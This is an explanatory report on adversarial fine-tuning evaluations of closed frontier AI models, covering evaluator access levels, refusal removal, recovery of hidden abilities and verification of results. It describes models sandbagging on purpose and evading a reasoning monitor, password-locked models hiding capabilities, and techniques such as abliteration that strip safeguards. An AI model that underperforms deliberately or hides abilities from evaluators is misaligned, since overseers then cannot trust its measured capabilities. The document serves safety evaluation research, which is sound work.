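# Testing closed AI models by fine-tuning when outside evaluators never hold the weights

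## Why evaluators want to fine-tune models and developers keep the weights

Adversarial fine-tuning tests an AI model for dangerous abilities. The tester trains a finished model further, much as an attacker would, until it stops refusing harmful requests or improves at a harmful task, and then measures what the altered model can do. Anyone can run this test on an open model, because the developer has put the model itself online for download. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, and most of the field call the most capable general-purpose models frontier models. Most of these are closed, meaning that customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back but can't download the model. Outside evaluators, including the American nonprofit METR, the British group Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, work under much the same restriction. Developers often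 let them question a new model before its release but are less willing to let them train it.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Someone who downloads an open model onto a rented server has its weights and can run or alter it without anyone's permission. Having custody of a model means having a usable copy on machines one controls, as opposed to permission to act on a copy that someone else holds. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, reports that OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of its model GPT-5.5 as well as the candidates for release.

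Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) distinguishes three kinds, including supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies questions with good answers, such as a few thousand laboratory problems solved by experts, and the software adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which for a language model is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct next word, added up over the answer. A trainer with more freedom can write a custom loss, for example by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that the training removes refusals without damaging general ability.

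In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This doesn't require worked answers. A model might try a thousand times to break into a practice computer and earn a point each time it retrieves a hidden file.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change the original weights. Its effect can be stored in an adapter, a small set of added weights. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, the software leaves a large grid of weights, W, unchanged and learns two thin grids, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With thin grids 16 wide, its adapter holds about 131,000, or less than one percent as many. A company can therefore keep one copy of a model on its servers and load a different adapter for each customer, such as a law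 firm or a hospital. An adapter is of little use without the original weights.

Developers also make helpful-only versions of their models, which they train to comply with requests but not to refuse them. A helpful-only version asked for a working computer exploit will write the best one it can, while the public version may decline. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and Meta report using helpful-only versions, or versions with reduced refusals, in some of their tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI reports giving outside researchers checkpoints with reduced refusals for biological, chemical and cybersecurity tests.

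### What a fine-tuning test could reveal

The most extreme scenario these tests address is theft of the weights. Many of a closed model's protections are filters that run on the developer's servers, so they would not apply to a stolen copy. The model's refusals are in the weights, but a thief can remove them with further training. Evaluators therefore learn little about what a stolen model could do by questioning it through its ordinary interface, with the filters on. Deciding how much skill, data and money to assume the thief has is a separate and large problem.

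Customers may also be able to buy fine-tuning. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Anthropic offered supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud, with safety measures in place, and that OpenAI offered it for three GPT-4.1 models, along with reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. The companies' flagships were then Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the argument from customer access applied fully only to models behind the frontier. Where it does apply, the argument seems strong. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users can modify, and cites a recommendation by the AI Evaluator Forum that evaluators should get it wherever users can fine-tune.

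Prompting may also fail to bring out what a model can already do. Evaluators call bringing out these capabilities elicitation, and fine-tuning is one of its stronger forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model in September, presents the company's test results as a lower bound and names fine-tuning as one way to potentially elicit more capability.

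In one test from the same document, unanswered questions left the model's score uncertain by 16 questions out of 60. The multiple-choice questions covered the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The model scored 63.33 percent, but it had refused or deflected many questions, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90.00 percent. OpenAI's warning line, based on experts' answers, was 80 percent, between the two scores. OpenAI cautiously took the higher score as an upper bound and treated the model as highly capable in biology. But a range of 63 to 90 percent is imprecise, and a version of the model that answered every question would have narrowed it.

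Evaluators can see when a model refuses, but they may not notice when it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately missed questions. The same monitor had caught nearly all of them when testing the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows only that the model can sandbag when instructed, but it still weakens any assurance based on questioning alone. Training on correct answers directly pushes a model to use what it knows, and Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning with a custom loss among the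 methods that could reduce the risk of missing sandbagging.

When a test finds no dangerous ability, how reassuring that is depends on how hard the evaluators tried to find one. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published work, and found in 2023 that querying a model was enough for many evaluations of the time, though evaluators would preferably query it after dedicated fine-tuning. The researchers they interviewed doubted that purely behavioural tests would suffice for later models.

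### Why developers refuse to hand over a copy

Developers of closed models rarely give evaluators the weights, although that would be the simplest way to let them fine-tune. A copy on an evaluator's machines gives thieves a second target, probably with weaker defences than the first, and the developer cannot recall weights once they are stolen.

The weights also contain trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to its output words. Someone with the weights could read these details directly. Evaluators often work for several competing developers and could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

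The developer's worry most specific to this kind of test is losing control of a harmful variant. A successful adversarial fine-tuning run produces a more dangerous model than the one the developer sells, and that model exists wherever the run took place. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. A developer that believes this about its own model has good reason to keep the version without safeguards on its own systems. OpenAI tightened security even within the company, using encryption and stricter access controls for GPT-6 Astra's checkpoints, according to its system card.

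The more a developer worries that weights given to outside evaluators could be stolen, the more reason it has to learn what a thief could do with the model. It can refuse to hand over the weights and still want the fine-tuning test run, but someone then has to find another way to run it.

### Degrees of access

Much of what evaluators need requires more access than an ordinary customer account gives, but not a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues divide this intermediate access into three levels.

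With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot change the model. This access can still go beyond what the public gets, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the ability to switch off safety filters.

Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind each output word. It also adds what the paper calls unfiltered fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model on data of their choosing, without a filter that rejects harmful data. Adversarial fine-tuning becomes possible at this level.

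White-box access lets evaluators read and change the model's internal states, see the gradients (how much and in which direction training would change each weight), and fine-tune with a custom loss. In principle, they can do all this without holding the weights, because the developer's servers could carry out the operations and return only the results.

The paper is inconsistent about whether fine-tuning counts as grey-box or white-box access. Its text first lists fine-tuning in general as white-box, but its table of access methods puts training on custom data under grey-box and only training with a custom loss function under white-box. The table is the better guide, since the paper bases its recommended packages of access on it. The table also matches a practical difference. Several developers already sell fine-tuning on a customer's file of examples, while a service that runs an outsider's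 loss function has to execute code the developer did not write.

Charnock and colleagues consider the grey-box package "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today, and they call it the current state of the art because companies have granted its parts before. As precedent for supervised fine-tuning on custom data, they cite a 2023 OpenAI document that appears to describe a service open to the public. If so, it shows that hosting the training is feasible, which hardly anyone doubts, but not that a developer has let evaluators train its newest model with the filters off. They cite no precedent for white-box access, and found that no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model as of January 2026.

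### What evaluators have received

The best public record of actual practice comes from a survey in which the Future of Life Institute asks companies about the testing they arranged before their latest release. One question concerns the highest level of technical access that any outside evaluator received. In the July 2025 version, the Future of Life Institute offered five answers, in ascending order:

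1. the standard interface, with the usual filters;
2. the same interface with safety filters disabled;
3. a helpful-only or base model (one without the later safety training), with no filters;
4. a "fine-tuning interface without safety gatekeeping";
5. direct access to read and write the model's internal activations or weights.

The fourth answer describes almost exactly what adversarial fine-tuning requires. None of the three companies that returned the survey that July chose it. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 edition covered eight companies, and its July 2026 edition covered nine, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. The six companies below are those for which at least one of the two editions contains relevant information.

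| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only or base model (GPT-5) | Helpful-only or base model (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | Safety filters disabled (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Safety filters disabled (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | No information (Llama 4) | Helpful-only or base model (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | Helpful-only or base model (Grok 4) | No information (Grok 4.1) |
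| Z.ai | Helpful-only or base model (GLM-4.6) | No outside testing (GLM-5) |
| Anthropic | Early snapshots; highest level not stated (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Pre-release checkpoints; highest level not stated (Claude Opus 4.7) |

No developer reached the fourth answer. Meta moved up between the two editions, while Z.ai, a Chinese developer, went from granting generous access to commissioning no outside tests.

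Offering evaluators a helpful-only model is a real concession, because it addresses refusals, which are a good part of the elicitation problem. On OpenAI's 60 biology questions, such a model should have produced an actual score. But testing it does not show what the model could learn from a few thousand new examples or a long run of reinforcement learning, which a thief or a paying customer might try. The developer also makes the helpful-only version, and an evaluator who can only query it has little way to tell how completely its refusals were removed.

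Developers also give evaluators little time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an evaluator was between two and three weeks. That would be too short for comfort in a serious fine-tuning attack even if the interface existed, since attackers rarely get the data and settings right on the first run.

Later documents show little change. On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) reported that for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through a query interface, plus a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR did not list fine-tuning access. It was broadly positive about the arrangement but warned that future models might learn to evade the developer's monitoring, and that checking for this would require deep access to internal systems.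 In September, OpenAI published the UK AI Security Institute's findings on how easily overseers can monitor GPT-6 Astra. The findings came from four evaluations based on the model's outputs, and the institute noted that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

Up to June 2026, no company in the Future of Life Institute's surveys had reported giving an outside evaluator an unfiltered fine-tuning interface before a release. This record is incomplete because Anthropic left the question unanswered in the latest edition and some companies did not respond to the survey. The survey also covers only tests before a release, so a private research collaboration could have gone further without appearing in it. Developers mostly choose what access to grant, and Apollo Research (2026) describes pre-release access for evaluators as something several companies have provided voluntarily.

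Three arrangements might let outsiders test a closed model by fine-tuning it without holding its weights. The developer can host a privileged fine-tuning endpoint, which lets approved evaluators train the model on the developer's servers without the filters applied to ordinary customers. It can admit evaluators to a secure environment on its premises, where they can work directly with the weights but cannot take them away. Or it can run the fine-tuning attack itself while evaluators oversee the work. The usefulness of each arrangement depends on whether the attack can be strong enough to make a null result informative and whether an outsider can verify the result.

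## What makes an adversarial fine-tuning test credible

A fine-tuning attack that succeeds is easy to interpret. If evaluators train a model for a weekend and it then writes exploits it couldn't write before, anyone with the same model, data and computers could do the same. A null result, where the evaluators' training runs produce nothing alarming, is harder to interpret because an attacker might succeed with runs the evaluators didn't try.

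A null result is credible to the extent that the test covered the attacks a particular attacker could carry out, so evaluators have to say which attacker they mean. A criminal group with a stolen copy of the weights, $50,000 for rented computers and no biologist can do much less than a state laboratory with the same copy. Five training runs on public data might be fair evidence of what the group could do, but almost no evidence of what the laboratory could do.

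Even a good test doesn't establish the most a model can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that testing a model without its safeguards only approximates the worst case, because nobody can be certain they have brought out all its capabilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that tests of safeguards match the adversary and adds that a test with too large a budget can overstate the danger.

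Whether a fine-tuning test covers a given attacker's options depends on five things:

1. **Training method.** The evaluators need the kinds of training that the attacker could use, such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or one after the other.
2. **Data.** Their examples and practice tasks need to be about as good as the attacker's.
3. **Compute.** They need to train for as long, and on as much hardware, as the attacker could afford.
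4. **Attempts with feedback.** They need to be able to look at a failed run, change something and try again, about as often as the attacker could.
5. **A strong test of the trained model.** They need to give the finished model the tools, time and retries that an attacker would give it.

A serious shortfall in any one of these can produce a null result even when the model is dangerous, and extra effort on another won't necessarily make up for it. For instance, training on poor examples for a month may be no better than training on them for a day.

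### Removing refusals and raising an ability

An attacker might fine-tune a model to make it comply with harmful requests it can already carry out but refuses, or to make it better at harmful tasks it can't yet do well enough. Improving the model's ability is usually much harder than getting it to comply.

Removing refusals is easy, at least on open models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning. Software tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, about 7,500 trials in all. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened,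 scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

Those 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, but larger models didn't seem harder to fine-tune into compliance. Hossain and colleagues used only 64 harmful examples and a search of 30 settings to bring a 32-billion-parameter model to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.93. No comparable public figures exist for closed frontier models, though there is no obvious reason why their refusals should be much more durable. A high score shows that a model complies in convincing detail, but the details may still be wrong.

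Raising a model's ability through supervised fine-tuning requires correct examples of difficult work, which few people can write. A virologist would need about a year to write 2,000 worked answers at an hour each. Reinforcement learning instead requires practice tasks and a reliable grader, which are easy to get in some fields and very hard to get in others. For example, a program can immediately check whether a model has broken into a practice computer, but checking whether a laboratory protocol works may take an expert's judgement or an experiment.

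Hacking is therefore the field where an attacker could improve a model with the fewest resources. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an imagined adversary an open 32-billion-parameter coding model and eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The adversary could not use a stronger model or any outside knowledge. It could let the agent retry tasks, give it more steps per try, have it revise its own instructions, train it on its own successful attempts, or redesign the software around it. Even with this tiny budget, performance on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles rose by more than 40 percent relative to the starting score. Only the training on successful attempts is fine-tuning, so the whole gain can't be credited to fine-tuning.

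Wei and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies and safety reports on hacking ability, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. Five allowed repeated tries and two varied the length of a try, but none trained the model on its own successes.

The essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, makes a broader complaint of the same kind. Companies could train a version of each model specifically to push one dangerous ability as far as it will go, and then test that version. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and its public reports contained limited evidence that it had followed through. (OpenAI did later attack its own open model, gpt-oss, in roughly this way.)

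### Recovering an ability that a model hides

Some cases fall between these two jobs. A model may be able to do a task yet fail at it without refusing, either because it is sandbagging or because its developer tried to delete the knowledge and only suppressed it. Researchers have studied this case more carefully than any other, because they can build models whose hidden abilities they know in advance.

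The basic design comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, in which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model. They then tried to recover the good performance by fine-tuning, without using the password. They could measure how much each method had missed because they could use the password to see what the model was really capable of, a check that evaluators of a real model don't have.

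On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training repeatedly on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked performance in others, sometimes even when the experimenters had locked each subject with a different password.

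When Greenblatt and colleagues used poor demonstrations from a weaker model, performance on several tasks stopped well short of the true level, no matter how many they added. They noted that this weakens conclusions from evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning was even less reliable. In each of 50 rounds of one variant, the locked model produced 640 answers and the experimenters trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse in mathematics. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it almost never produced a correct answer.

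A password lock is an artificial way to hide a capability, and perhaps an easy one to break. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the lock from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired the lock later, though still not much.

Attempts to delete knowledge have held up no better. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On a four-choice test where guessing scores 25 percent, the original model scored 70. One of the better removal methods lowered the score to 24, and the strongest tampering attack raised it back to 71. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, which seems too little to teach a model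 biology from scratch, so the knowledge was presumably still there. One method kept the score to 36 after the most effective attack, but it damaged the model's ability to write fluent sentences.

The most realistic experiment is a game that the UK AI Security Institute played with the research group FAR.AI and a researcher at Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on at least one test, and a blue team had to identify those two. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly when it wasn't allowed to train them and two when it was, which is still worse than guessing.

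Fine-tuning worked better than that poor result suggests. Training on one correct demonstration of a test restored full performance in both underperforming models, and the blue team caught one of them this way. The other, called Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles that required tools. The blue team had 80 person-hours for the whole phase and ran out of time before it could set up training on such tasks.

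Two substitutes for training on the test itself failed. The blue team trained Oak on other tasks and saw no improvement on the hacking puzzles, unlike in the password experiments of 2024, where training on one subject had easily unlocked others. The team also trained the models to stop refusing, which cut refusals to near zero but did not bring back hidden abilities and made performance on most tests worse. This matters for evaluators who receive a helpful-only version, since a model can comply with every request and still hide what it can do.

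The training method can matter as much as the task. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some models trained to underperform resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised training on correct examples restored their ability within roughly 10 to 100 steps. Evaluators who could use only reinforcement learning would have reported a null result for those models.

All of this is encouraging for supervised fine-tuning if someone can supply correct examples. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to supply them once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. For frontier models in 2026, that is a practical concern in at least some fields, and the alternative, reinforcement learning, is less reliable.

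### When training teaches the ability

Training can also raise a model's score without revealing hidden ability. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 13 percentage points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so most of the gain from training can't have been ability that Oak was hiding behind the password. Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team wrongly continued to suspect it. On a test of noughts and crosses, most models scored nearly perfectly after training, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

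Evaluators who want to know whether a model deceived them have to determine whether fine-tuning revealed an ability it was hiding or taught it a new one. They could try giving the same training to a model they trust and comparing the gains. Taylor and colleagues had such a reference model, but it also gained 10 points on one test, so the comparison is noisy.

The distinction between unlocking an ability and teaching one matters less to an evaluator asking what a thief could do, because a thief can do both. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having an ability only if some reasonable prompt would bring it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask for a translation but can't include a French dictionary. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily add, but a test of a stolen model should include them.

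The thief still needs training data. Suppose evaluators train a model on 5,000 answers by weapons specialists and it becomes dangerous. This shows what the model can do for someone who already employs weapons specialists, and such a person may not need the model. Wei and colleagues ruled out outside knowledge because it would obscure how much of the danger came from the model. Data that is too good can make a test as misleading as data that is too poor, so evaluators should report where their data came from.

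### Compute and the number of attempts

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences built into open models, starts from the fact that an attacker decides how long to train after the developer has chosen a model's defences and released it. It also describes earlier work that repeated the published attacks on two such defences with small changes, such as a new random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices), a different learning-rate schedule or different training data. These changes were enough to overturn the original conclusions.

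Hossain and colleagues clearly showed how a weak attack can make a defence look effective. They tuned a defence called Booster on an 8-billion-parameter model and attacked it with at most 64 training steps on data that was 2 percent harmful. The model's harmfulness score was only 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the defence they tried ended with a score of 0.82 or above.

The number of attempts matters for a simpler reason. Most training recipes fail, and evaluators don't know beforehand which ones will work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 percent of the plausible recipes for some dangerous ability would succeed, and that evaluators draw recipes independently. The chance that *n* runs include at least one success is then

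1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 23 percent for 5 runs and 95 percent for 60. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Share of recipes that succeed | 5 runs | 20 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each fine-tuning run has a 5 percent chance of success, and the evaluators can do 5 runs while a thief can do 60, there is about a 74 percent chance that all of the evaluators' runs fail and at least one of the thief's succeeds. A null result from five runs would be close to worthless as evidence about that thief.

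Real runs are rarely independent, because evaluators tend to reuse the same dataset and software, and a flaw in either affects every run. Suppose the dataset has an even chance of being useless, and that 10 percent of recipes succeed if it isn't. The average success rate is still 5 percent, but 60 runs now produce a success only about half the time, and running 600 wouldn't help. The evaluators would do better to spend the money on a second dataset.

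A competent team learns from a failed run by looking at how the loss changed and reading some of the model's answers, so its next attempt is usually better. If the chance of success rose from 5 percent on the first run to 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent on the next four, the chance of at least one success would be 56 percent, compared with 23 percent if every run had a 5 percent chance. The searches in *TamperBench* also used feedback, with software choosing new settings based on earlier scores.

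Evaluators have to finish each run before they can use its results to improve the next. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave three weeks as the upper end of their longest access periods. If training takes two days and testing takes one, that would allow seven attempts in a row. Evaluators could run more in parallel, but they couldn't use the results of one parallel run to improve another.

Nobody knows the true success rate for any dangerous ability in a frontier model, and "plausible recipes" isn't a precisely defined set, so the formula can't turn a null result into a probability of safety. It is more useful for judging whether a test was obviously too small. To judge that, a reader needs to know how many runs the evaluators made, how much the runs differed and whether results were still improving when the evaluators stopped.

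### Testing the trained model

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues let their search maximise harmfulness without requiring the model to stay competent, one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 59 to 18 percent on the general test. It would agree to almost any request but probably couldn't help much. An evaluator who trained a model this way and then measured its skill at biology could get a low score and mistake a broken model for a safe one. Testing general ability before and after training catches this and takes little effort.

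A credible test also gives the trained model adequate tools and time. On long tasks, performance depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its progress, and on how long the model may work. OpenAI cites a hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the top of that range, so such a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI recommends saying so in the report, along with the number of retries, the cost and, where possible, the expected cost of each success.

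Retries can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If an agent solves a puzzle once in 12 tries, its success rate is about 8 percent. But an attacker who can make 10 of those 12 tries and needs only one to work has an 83 percent chance of success. Wei and colleagues point out that this holds where the attacker can start afresh each time, as when guessing the password to a stolen file. It doesn't hold for a login page that locks the account after a few failures.

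Scores can also come out too high. OpenAI describes a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes that exploited flaws in the tasks. This risk is probably greater after reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever the grader accepts. Apparent successes in a fine-tuning attack therefore deserve the same inspection as failures.

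### Does a credible test require custody?

The five requirements don't mention who holds the weights. There is nevertheless a straightforward argument that evaluators need their own copy:

1. A thief who has the weights can perform any operation on them.
2. A worst-case test must match what the thief can do.
3. Only custody lets an evaluator perform any operation.
4. Therefore a worst-case test requires custody.

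Nobody can restrict what a thief does with stolen weights, but the thief can still do only what he can afford and knows how to do. A frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware just to run, let alone to train sixty times. An attacker who buys fine-tuning as a customer is also limited to what the interface allows. To test what that attacker could do, evaluators need the same access as a customer, with the same filters, and perhaps a lot of time.

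Evaluators need the freedom to perform any operation on a model because fine-tuning isn't the only way to alter it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, studied open models with built-in protection against harmful fine-tuning. Simple, well-known attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. One such technique is abliteration, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. An evaluator who could only fine-tune might have concluded that these models were safe.

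A test has to reach a result at least as bad as the thief's, but it doesn't have to follow the same steps, so the second premise is too strong as it stands. Che and colleagues compare this to structural engineering, where a building must withstand loads well beyond any expected, whatever their source. Their results give the idea some support. Across 65 altered versions of Llama, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompting attacks on 64. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 against a private prompting attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team.

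The study also examined how much its 11 prompting and tampering attacks overlapped. In a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table of results, three patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well the attacks worked. If that held generally, evaluators could cover most of the danger with a few well-chosen operations and wouldn't need unlimited freedom.

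I would not lean on it very heavily.

 

That evidence is thin for such a general conclusion. All 65 models were derived from one small Llama model. The strongest pattern was the difference between the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks and everything else, so those two are not interchangeable with the rest. They also differed considerably from each other. This suggests that evaluators need several different operations, including fine-tuning, though probably not every conceivable one.

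The third premise is the weakest. Custody means both possessing the weights and being free to work on them, but an evaluator can have some of that freedom without possession if the developer's servers carry out the evaluator's operations. Whether a test is strong enough then depends on which operations the developer permits and how many runs it pays for.

Holding the weights doesn't guarantee a strong test either. An evaluator with a copy of the weights and a small cluster might manage five runs on a frontier model, while an evaluator without a copy might get sixty on the developer's hardware. By the calculation above, the second evaluator would be much more likely to find a recipe that works. Evaluators who hold the weights also still need expert data and a reliable grader.

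The permissions an evaluator needs depend on the attack. To remove refusals, an evaluator may need little more than supervised fine-tuning on a few dozen unfiltered examples, with abliteration as a check. Improving a model's capabilities requires much more, including reinforcement learning with the evaluator's own tasks and grader, long runs, and repeated revisions to the training recipe. A developer could easily grant enough access to test whether refusals can be removed but far too little to test whether capabilities can be improved.

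If an evaluator has a copy of the weights and, during a test, thinks of an operation that isn't on the list, she can try it that afternoon. Without a copy, she has to explain the idea to the developer and wait for permission, which someone who had stolen the weights would not have to do.

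## What independent verification of a result requires

Suppose a developer announces that it fine-tuned its new model sixty times, that no version became dangerous, and that an outside group verified the result. "Verified" could refer to any of five claims:

1. Identity: the model under attack was the one customers use, or differed from it in known ways.
2. Execution: the training ran as specified, on the stated data and for the stated time.
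3. Completeness: the developer reported every run.
4. Measurement: the scores are right.
5. Interpretation: the conclusion follows from a threshold that someone fixed before the test.

An outsider who has confirmed one of these claims may know nothing about the others. For example, she could rescore every answer correctly without noticing that the answers came from an old checkpoint. Each claim can be false because of a mistake, or because a developer that wants to release its model made it look safer than it is. Evidence that would reveal a mistake is often little help in detecting this kind of deception.

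### Which model the evaluators attacked

Developers keep many versions of a model, so they can easily serve the wrong one by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers may also have an incentive to swap versions deliberately, because the one most useful to customers may not be the one that does best in an evaluation. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it.

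A file fingerprint, or hash, is a stronger identifier. Software computes this short string from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the developer publishes the hash of the model it tested and later the hash of the model it released, anyone can check whether they match. But an outsider without the weights can't compute the hash, and must trust the developer's claim that its servers loaded that file, unless they use secure hardware that can sign a statement of what it loaded. The published hash is still useful, because an inspector or a whistleblower could later show that it was false.

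Evaluators can also compare models by their answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected short answers to the same prompts from two sources, A and B, and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. They then calculated

D = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

If A and B are the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, software shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D after each shuffle.

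With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting changes such as watermarking or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them served models that differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

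Evaluators of a closed model could run this comparison without the weights by taking one set of answers from the public product and the other from the test interface. But the test is very sensitive. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. A helpful-only version would therefore almost certainly fail it, and the evaluators couldn't tell whether removing refusals was the only change. They would do better to ask for the released model first, check that it matches the public product, and fine-tune from there.

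Legitimate differences in how a company runs a model also complicate the comparison. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several that providers usually leave undocumented, including hidden instructions and the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. An auditor who ignores them may accuse an honest provider of substituting another model. The method in *API-TAIL* tries to allow for these differences, but the auditor needs the weights to run it. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also requires the weights, since it assumes the auditor has a faithful reference copy of the model.

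Deliberate substitution can be very hard to detect from text alone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish models from their quantized versions, but accuracy stayed around 50 percent, the same as guessing. On smaller models, the test by Gao and colleagues detected quantization less than 20 percent of the time. Mixing genuine answers with substituted ones made detection harder. The model's probabilities for each output word gave better evidence, and evaluators with grey-box access would have them.

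These results are less discouraging for safety tests than they look. Cai and colleagues studied providers that might save money by substituting a quantized model, which keeps most of the original's abilities. A developer hiding a dangerous ability would have to substitute a noticeably weaker model, and classifiers in earlier work could distinguish unrelated models about 98 percent of the time. A version that has lost only its knowledge of virology and is otherwise nearly the same would be harder to detect.

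A more serious weakness is that the developer knows which requests come from the evaluators. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. A developer could do this more easily, since the evaluators have their own account. It could serve the genuine model during the identity check and switch to a weaker one when training starts. The evaluators couldn't repeat this check after training, because a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from the public one.

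### Whether the training ran as specified

Fine-tuning can go wrong without producing an error message. The software may cut off long examples, a forgotten filter may drop the harmful ones, or the server may answer questions with the original model because nobody loaded the new adapter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) says that finding the right settings often takes weeks or months of testing. It recommends that auditors get the developer's existing code and settings, which is sensible but leaves them relying on the developer to pass on its best recipe.

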